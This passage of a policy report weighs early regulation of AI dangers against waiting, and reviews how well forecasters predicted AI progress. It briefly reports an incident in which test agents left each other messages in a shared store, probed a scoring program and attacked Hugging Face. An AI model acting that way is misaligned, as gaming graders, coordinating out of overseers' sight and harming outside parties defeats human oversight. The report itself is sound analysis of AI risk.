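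The later fate of those laws is closer to what the theories would predict. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the most demanding one, and Biden's order lasted fifteen months. The EU's AI Act is the exception, because it is binding and took effect more or less on time. Two hard cases are weak evidence for a rule, but both suggest that governments will prepare early when doing so demands little of them and specialists have already done the design work.

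### The case for waiting

Focusing on visible danger is often good policy, and some of the people most worried about AI have defended it, although this report has so far treated it as a failing.

Amodei favoured only transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, although he already thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon. He worried that fixed rules would miss the worst dangers. He also cites an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Companies' published safety procedures and incident reports would supply some of that information for a better law later.

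He concedes that he had little choice. AI looked like the latest consumer app to anyone who considered only what it could do at the time, and few policymakers would have listened. By June 2026 he thought the evidence now existed, and he proposed testing models the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Congress created that agency after a mid-air collision, which makes it a slightly awkward analogy for his plan to keep up with AI.

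Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more thorough case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a model can do from how fast people adopt it. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work as well as buy the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as gradually, which would give society time to adjust. They reject policies that assume superintelligence is coming, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, because those policies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb many kinds of shock, and want defences where attacks land, for example in email filters and software patches.

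Experience in 2026 partly supports them. Basic defences against Mythos remained useful against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the Hugging Face attack gives them some support, because OpenAI had ordinary monitoring software but had not used it on those tests. But their argument about slow adoption does not cover that attack, because the agents did the damage before OpenAI had put the model to any outside use. It also does not cover the finding about encryption, which matters as soon as one laboratory makes it.

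Other sceptics doubted that even Mythos was a great danger. James Lewis, a security specialist at the think tank CEPA, thinks the leading cyber powers have probably had similar abilities for years. China has already broken into research facilities, infrastructure and tens of millions of household devices. Russian-speaking gangs already succeed so often that a better tool mainly saves them money. The biggest gains would go to weaker states and less skilled criminals. He therefore expected a surge in ordinary cybercrime, which would be expensive and unpleasant but would not threaten humanity's existence.

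Lewis rightly points out that attackers were already succeeding without AI. By September there was still no comparable rise in attacks, so even his modest forecast had been too pessimistic up to then. His remedy is to make hackers fear punishment, which he thinks governments should have been doing for the past decade. That might work on gangs and foreign intelligence services, but it would have done nothing about the agents in July, which had no sponsor to punish. He also asserts that no AI product creates existential risk, but his evidence is all about hacking.

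Present harms are also certain. Criminals attack hospitals now, and a government that moves its best security staff to a hypothetical danger will leave some hospital less protected. If the danger then does not appear, officials will find it harder to get people to take the next warning seriously, as happened to some extent after OpenAI held back GPT-2.

### When waiting costs too much

A rough calculation helps to separate the cases. Let *C* be the cost of a measure and *q* the chance that the danger appears. Let *m* be the chance that a measure designed today turns out to be the right one, and *G* the harm that occurs between the first demonstration and a working defence. Suppose that a government which waits always gets the measure right. Its expected cost is *q* × (*C* + *G*). A government that acts now pays *C* for certain, and if the danger appears and the measure turns out to be wrong,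 it has to start again. Its expected cost is *C* + *q* × (1 − *m*) × (*C* + *G*). Acting now is cheaper if

*q* × *m* × (*C* + *G*) > *C*

If *q* and *m* are both one half, preparing early is worthwhile only if *G* is more than three times *C*. Waiting was plausibly right for patching software after Mythos, at least for the big companies that got private access, because the gap lasted only weeks. Preparing early is right for a pandemic, because a vaccine takes about 11 months even at emergency speed, and the harm in that time would be far more than three times the cost of preparing. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber ones, because the attacker has a strong advantage.

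Early action on encryption passes easily because Shor had proved which systems would fail, which made *m* high. SB 53 passes because disclosure costs little. A strict law on loss of control is harder to judge. The harm could be enormous, but nobody knows *q*, and *m* may be low because researchers do not yet know what would work. In that situation, a government can put off the expensive rules and raise *m* by paying for research and for people who can test models.

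The formula overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that a government that acts late always chooses well. The American government's choices in June 2026 do not inspire much confidence in that assumption.

### What forecasters got right

People who prefer to wait often say that nobody can predict AI, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on this. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He checked the figures in an article he had published in March 2025 and the formal predictions he made from that August for LEAP, a forecasting panel. He compared them with the forecasts of AI experts, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events.

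Nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the main group that had expected progress to be too fast, though only slightly. Things they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

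The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

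Todd's explanation of his own errors recalls Wagenaar and Sagaria. He had not appreciated that on an exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Todd marked his own work, which calls for some caution, though he mostly marked himself down. A more serious problem is that the forecasts are not independent. If progress in general was faster than expected, people would have underestimated mathematics, coding and revenue all at once, so the ten misses may all come from one mistake. Any review written after a period of fast progress will also make the people who predicted it look good.

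Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress to the end of 2025. The respondents were inclined to take AI seriously. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Their median forecasts for tests of general ability came close to the actual results.

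In an older tournament, held in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about dangers to humanity and about related technologies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers. On four AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%.

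| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel Todd joined | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
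| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) score, end of 2025 | The same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) score, end of 2025 | The same | 62% | 82% |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters in 2022 | 2.3% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The carbon figure shows that people don't always underestimate technology. The same forecasters were also far too hopeful about green hydrogen. AI forecasts have not always been too slow, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" at first glance.

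Still, the record is good enough to conclude that AI progress is partly predictable. Extending the recent trend would have produced reasonably good forecasts, better than those of most experts who used their judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that continued the current trend on each question beat the individual forecasters.

### Forecasting progress and forecasting a danger

Predicting that models will improve is much easier than predicting what harm they will do. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, forecasters were nearly right about mathematics and machine-learning research, but of the five tests of ability, they were furthest off on hacking. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "High" in 2025, which it did. That one result is weak evidence of a mistake, but Epoch AI found that many forecasters had specifically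 doubted that a model could give much help to a non-expert, and a separate study found the same mistake among superforecasters and biologists.

The forecasters did better on OpenAI's rating for hacking. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the rating from low to medium during 2025, and the company did. So a government that asked this group at the start of 2025, more than a year before Mythos, would have heard that AI hacking was likely to become a bigger problem.

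Some forecasts of AI's effects on society have been too low and others too high. Epoch AI's respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth. So far, models have improved rapidly while much of ordinary life has changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

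Specific incidents are even harder to predict. Anyone who followed the trend in 2025 could have predicted that AI agents would be able to break into a company by mid-2026. To predict the attack on Hugging Face, they would also have needed to guess that OpenAI would give its agents impossible exercises, that the agents would find a shared store where they could leave messages, and that they would try to find out how a scoring program worked.

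Forecasters' track records help least in judging the most extreme dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so the best forecasters can't settle the argument between ControlAI and James Lewis. Anyone can build a good record for a few years by predicting that nothing terrible will happen. A formula that predicted no change did well in the tournament, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely disasters that did not happen.

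The trend in general ability is reliable enough for an agency to estimate how soon it will need harder tests, more staff or a new threshold. It is too vague to justify an expensive defence against one particular danger, which requires specific evidence such as an uplift study or Shor's proof. Forecasts are also more useful when they include predictions that others can check. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had named two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. An agency could do the same for hacking, biology and loss of control every January. If models had managed most of the harder tasks by August, the agency would know that its plans were running late.
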